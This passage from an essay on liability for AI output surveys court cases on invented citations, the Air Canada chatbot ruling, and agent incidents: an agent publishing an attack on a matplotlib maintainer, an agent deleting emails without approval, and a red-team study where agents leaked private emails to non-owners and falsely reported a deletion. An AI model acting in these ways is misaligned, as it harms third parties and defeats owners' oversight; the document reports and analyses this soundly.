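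The bill could apply to private users. Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* explains that it counts a person who uses an AI system for personal purposes as a deployer. But deployers would be liable mainly for substantially modifying a system or intentionally misusing it, so a person who carelessly trusted a wrong answer would not normally be liable under the bill. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* adds that a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent. Most users would therefore avoid liability while the developer is in business, but some could be liable if it went bankrupt.

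Britain has no general statute on AI liability. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products but defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is unclear whether the Act covers software supplied online. In 2025 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, announced a review of product liability that would consider AI.

Parliament has already made insurers pay first for accidents caused by self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove that the owner was careless, and the owner pays a premium rather than the full compensation. The act applies only to vehicles that the government has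 listed as able to drive themselves safely.

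## Cases in which people and firms answered for AI output

Judges, regulators and clients settled the best-known disputes over AI output under older rules about professional duties, contracts and negligence, because the new liability laws came too late to apply. Many of the people held responsible had adopted text that an AI system wrote. Among them, courts have described the conduct of lawyers in the most detail.

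### Lawyers who filed invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an airline passenger's lawyers filed a document in a New York federal court that relied on cases ChatGPT had made up. According to *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), an English High Court judgment that surveys such incidents, the opposing lawyer and the court could not find seven of the cases, so the judge ordered copies. One of the passenger's lawyers then asked ChatGPT to summarise the cases instead of looking for them, and filed what it produced. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the judge found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly through "conscious avoidance".

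Asking an AI system whether material it made up is real does not verify that material. But the finding of bad faith puts these lawyers' conduct closer to recklessness than to negligence, so the case does not show whether a user who was only careless deserves blame.

In one of two cases before the High Court, Frederick Ayinde was suing the London borough of Haringey for failing to house him while it reviewed his application. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. When the council's solicitor pointed this out, the barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the false citations as "cosmetic errors". A judge found her conduct improper and unreasonable, and ordered her and the law centre that had hired her to pay the council £2,000 each.

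The barrister denied using AI, and the High Court did not decide whether she had. It concluded that either she had included the fake cases deliberately or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Either would be contempt of court, which requires more than negligence. The court chose not to pursue contempt proceedings, partly because the people who trained and supervised her might also have been at fault. It referred her to her regulator. It also referred the solicitor who ran the law centre to his, because he had done too little after the council's warning.

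A paralegal at the centre had sent the dismissive reply, and at first the documents made it look as if she had written it. The High Court cleared her completely after confidential internal emails were disclosed, showing that she had passed every question to the barrister or her supervisor. Without that disclosure, she could easily have become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

In the other case, a solicitor had to answer for AI text that he had not prompted, because he put it before a court. His client, Hamad Al-Haroun, was suing two banks for £89.4 million and did his own legal research with AI tools and other online sources. The solicitor relied on this research without checking it. Of the 45 citations that reached the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist, and one was a fake decision attributed to the judge hearing the application. Al-Haroun apologised and tried to take all the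 responsibility. The High Court noted his candour but held that his mistakes did not excuse the solicitor, whom it referred to his regulator. The court was exercising a power over lawyers, so it did not decide how much blame the client deserved.

The High Court compared using AI to relying on a trainee's work or an internet search. In each case, the lawyer must check the result against an authoritative source. The court also doubted a tax tribunal's suggestion that users could reduce the danger by telling the system not to answer when it is unsure.

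Lawyers and people representing themselves have continued to cite invented cases in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material made up by AI. It listed about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill reports that it listed 2,184 by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American. Some courts now exclude repeat offenders. *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (Dino, 2026) describes a lawyer who had repeatedly failed to verify AI-assisted submissions.

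On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland attorney who had cited four invented cases in a lawsuit against the city. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that when a federal court asked for copies, she filed 1,395 pages of other cases, offered three substitutes at a hearing, and did not confirm that she had used AI until the judge asked. The federal court ordered her to pay $7,500 but declined to hold her client in contempt. The Ohio court also suspended her for neglecting clients and making false statements in other matters, one of which had led to a $625,000 malpractice judgment, so the case does not show that the invented citations alone would have led to an indefinite suspension.

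Penalties like these are a poor measure of how much blame the original mistake deserved, because much of the punishment is for what lawyers do afterwards. In February 2026, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian* to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

### Deloitte's refund

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report reviewed a system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that do not exist. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version, which removed the false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, and disclosed that its staff had used a generative AI system. It agreed to refund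 the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

Deloitte answered for the report because the firm had sold it. No court found Deloitte at fault, and the refund did not show who, if anyone, had skipped a check. The firm's responsibility was closer to vicarious liability than to blame, although someone there had probably been careless.

The refund also resembles a loss of credit. The government had paid for expert work, but the invented references were not that. If the recommendations were sound, Deloitte had still earned some of its fee, so a partial refund was reasonable.

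### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. It also linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused to pay.

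The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

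The tribunal ruled that Air Canada had been negligent, but it knew almost nothing about how much care the airline had taken, since Air Canada gave it no information about what kind of chatbot it used. The tribunal inferred carelessness mainly from a misleading answer that Air Canada could not justify, which comes close to strict liability. The conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the chatbot may not have used generative AI.

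Like the lawyers, Moffatt had relied on an automated answer without checking it, but the tribunal considered this reasonable. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Lawyers owe the court a duty of accuracy, and by 2025 they had plenty of warnings that chatbots invent cases. Moffatt had no such duty and was asking a company about its own rules. Whether it is careless to trust a machine's answer therefore depends on who is trusting it and what they intend to do with it.

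### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent submitted a small change to the library's code. Shambaugh rejected it, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, quotes a statement from the agent's anonymous operator, who was its user and deployer. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". According to the statement, the operator did not tell the agent to attack Shambaugh and did not read the post before it appeared. After the agent reported that people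 were unhappy, the operator's only guidance was "you should act more professional".

The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down" when it was right, and not to be "an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared.

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an agent. If the operator directed the attack, the instruction itself was wrong and there is no gap in responsibility.

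If the agent acted alone, the operator can be blamed only for earlier choices. The operator let the agent publish without review, discouraged it from asking for help, and gave it a combative personality or let it give itself one. Nobody could have predicted this particular post, but an agent with those instructions was quite likely to be rude in public to someone who rejected its work, and requiring the operator's approval for posts about named people would have taken very little effort. That seems enough for negligence. If the agent wrote the combative lines itself, the operator is less to blame for its tone but more to blame for not monitoring how it was changing.

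The operator has even less excuse for what happened after the post appeared. The agent ran for six more days, and the attack stayed online even after the agent posted an apology. By then the operator knew about the harm and could have stopped the agent, so the blame does not depend on an earlier choice. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment". That is hardly an excuse, because experimenting on people who have not agreed to take part calls for more supervision.

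The operator nevertheless faced no known penalty. Someone was to blame, but Shambaugh did not know who. The model developers were also poorly placed to notice a problem, since the operator had switched between models from several companies and none of them could see everything the agent was doing. This gap in accountability would exist even if philosophers all agreed that the operator was at fault.

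The incident also led to a case of careless adoption. According to The Shamblog, Ars Technica's senior AI reporter used AI that made up quotations in the site's coverage of the attack. The missed check is obvious, because a reporter can ask the person quoted whether they said it.

### An owner who took the blame

Later in February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent to her email. She told it to suggest which messages to delete and wait for her approval, but it began deleting messages without her approval. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using. Yue thought the agent had lost her instruction when it condensed its record of their conversation, which it did because her inbox was so large. She publicly called the incident a "rookie mistake".

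Yue may have accepted more blame than she deserved. Her instruction was sensible, and she had already tried the agent on a smaller inbox. Her mistake was relying on a written instruction instead of a permission setting. The messages were her own, so nobody else had much to complain about, and it is easier to take responsibility then than when a stranger wants an explanation, as Shambaugh did.

### When an agent obeys someone other than its owner

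An agent can also do harm on the orders of someone its owner never authorised. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited 20 AI researchers to try to break a group of agents over two weeks. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. Most of the tests involved "non-owners", who could message the agent but had no authority over it.

One agent managed the inbox of an invented man whose emails contained his Social Security number, bank account number and medical details. It refused when a non-owner asked for the Social Security number, but when the non-owner asked for the whole email, it sent it with all the private details included. Another agent gave a non-owner who claimed to be in a hurry a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine.

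Shapira and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether responsibility for such a leak lies with the person who requested the emails or with whoever created the agent without adequate safeguards. Both may be to blame. Someone who tricks an agent into handing over private emails intends the harm, much like a person who uses an innocent agent to commit a crime. The owner may have been negligent in letting strangers instruct an agent that could read private mail. The developer may share the blame if it knew its model would send a whole document after refusing to reveal one line of it.

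The question matters most to people who had only written to the owner. One of the planted emails contained a friend's personal secret. The friend had no say in whether an agent could read the message, so she would have a complaint against the owner as well as the person who tricked the agent.

In another test, the harm fell on the agent's owner. A non-owner emailed the agent a secret and then pressed it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup, and the non-owner approved this twice. The owner had to reinstall the email software. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. An owner who checks an agent's work only by reading its reports may therefore miss such errors.

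The study shows that such failures can happen, but not how often. The agents had unrestricted access to their own machines, and researchers were trying to make them fail. The agents did refuse some of the more suspicious requests. Still, the study's publication makes it harder for an owner with a similar setup to claim that nobody could have foreseen a leak.

People affected by an agent may also struggle to get a mistake corrected. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public sources about AI agents, mostly research papers and technical documents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records for monitoring what an agent did. Only six clearly showed where a person could step in, two how to repair a mistake, and one how to challenge an action. The sources may omit controls that exist. A record of the harm is of little use to someone in Shambaugh's position if there is nobody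 to send it to.

### The cases by type of act

The table compares the cases by what people did with the system.

| Act | Case | What went unchecked | Who answered, and on what ground | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting | *Mata v. Avianca* | Whether the cases existed | Two lawyers and their firm, for bad faith | $5,000 |
| Adopting, if the barrister used AI | *Ayinde* | Whether the cases existed | The barrister and law centre, for improper and unreasonable conduct | £2,000 each, and referral to regulators |
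| Client consulting AI, solicitor adopting | Al-Haroun | The client's research | The solicitor, for failing to check it | Referral to his regulator |
| Adopting | The Ohio attorney | Whether the cases existed | The attorney, for dishonesty and other misconduct | $7,500, then indefinite suspension |
| Adopting | Deloitte | References and a quotation | Deloitte, as the seller of the report | Partial refund |
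| Leaving a system to answer customers | *Moffatt* | Whether the chatbot's answer matched the airline's policy | Air Canada, for negligent misrepresentation | C$812.02 |
| Instructing, then leaving unsupervised | Shambaugh | The blog post | Nobody by name | None known |
| Instructing, then leaving unsupervised | Yue | The deletions | Yue, by her own admission | Lost emails |

No court in these cases punished anyone for an instruction alone, and the instructions were mostly harmless, as far as anyone knows. By contrast, users who asked Grok for sexualised images of real people made requests that were wrong in themselves. The people and companies that received formal penalties had presented a system's words to somebody entitled to rely on them. Nobody was formally penalised for what the two agents left to work alone did, although the attack on Shambaugh was arguably worse than a misquoted refund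 policy.

### Whether good output would have earned credit

If ChatGPT had found real and relevant cases, the lawyers in *Mata* would probably have received the usual credit. Judges rarely ask who found a precedent, and a client who wins is likely to thank the lawyer. According to the asymmetry thesis, the lawyers would have deserved little of that credit, because they put little effort into the research. Deloitte would likewise have kept its whole fee if the AI output in its report had been accurate. The original report did not mention AI, so the client would have assumed that consultants had done the work.

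Air Canada would have earned no praise for a correct answer, since customers expect a company to describe its own policies accurately. The agent's operator might have deserved some credit for the idea of using an agent on scientific software. But the operator gave the agent very little guidance, so the operator would have had a weak claim to credit for any bug the agent fixed.

These cases therefore support the asymmetry thesis as a claim about what people deserve, but not as a prediction of what they receive. As long as nobody knew they had used AI, the lawyers and consultants could get full credit for good work as well as blame for bad work. The experiment by Earp and colleagues suggests that they would have received less credit if they had disclosed it.

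### Why court cases are not a fair sample

Charlotin's database counts court decisions, so it cannot show how often lawyers who use AI make mistakes. It also includes warnings and cases in which people represented themselves. Vaquill counted 587 American entries that involved a lawyer, and only 116 of those recorded a professional sanction.

False case citations are unusually easy to catch because the opposing side has a reason to look them up, and it is hard to dispute that a case does not exist. No opposing party checks a leaflet for a wrong dose, and a patient who falls ill may never suspect the leaflet. Failures by AI agents may be even harder to notice, especially for newcomers. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had never experienced a particular failure thought it would be harder to notice than people who had experienced it did.

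Money may also affect who ends up in court. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly came from solo practices or small firms. Small firms may check less because they have fewer staff, or large firms may catch more of their mistakes before a judge sees them. Large companies can also settle a complaint privately, as Deloitte did with its client.

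Careful users are probably the group most underrepresented in court records. A lawyer who looks up every case an AI cites will find the invented ones and remove them, so nobody hears about it. Responsibility gaps would be just as hard to find in these records, because a person injured despite everyone's care may have nobody to accuse of negligence and no reason to sue. Their absence from court is weak evidence that responsibility gaps do not happen.
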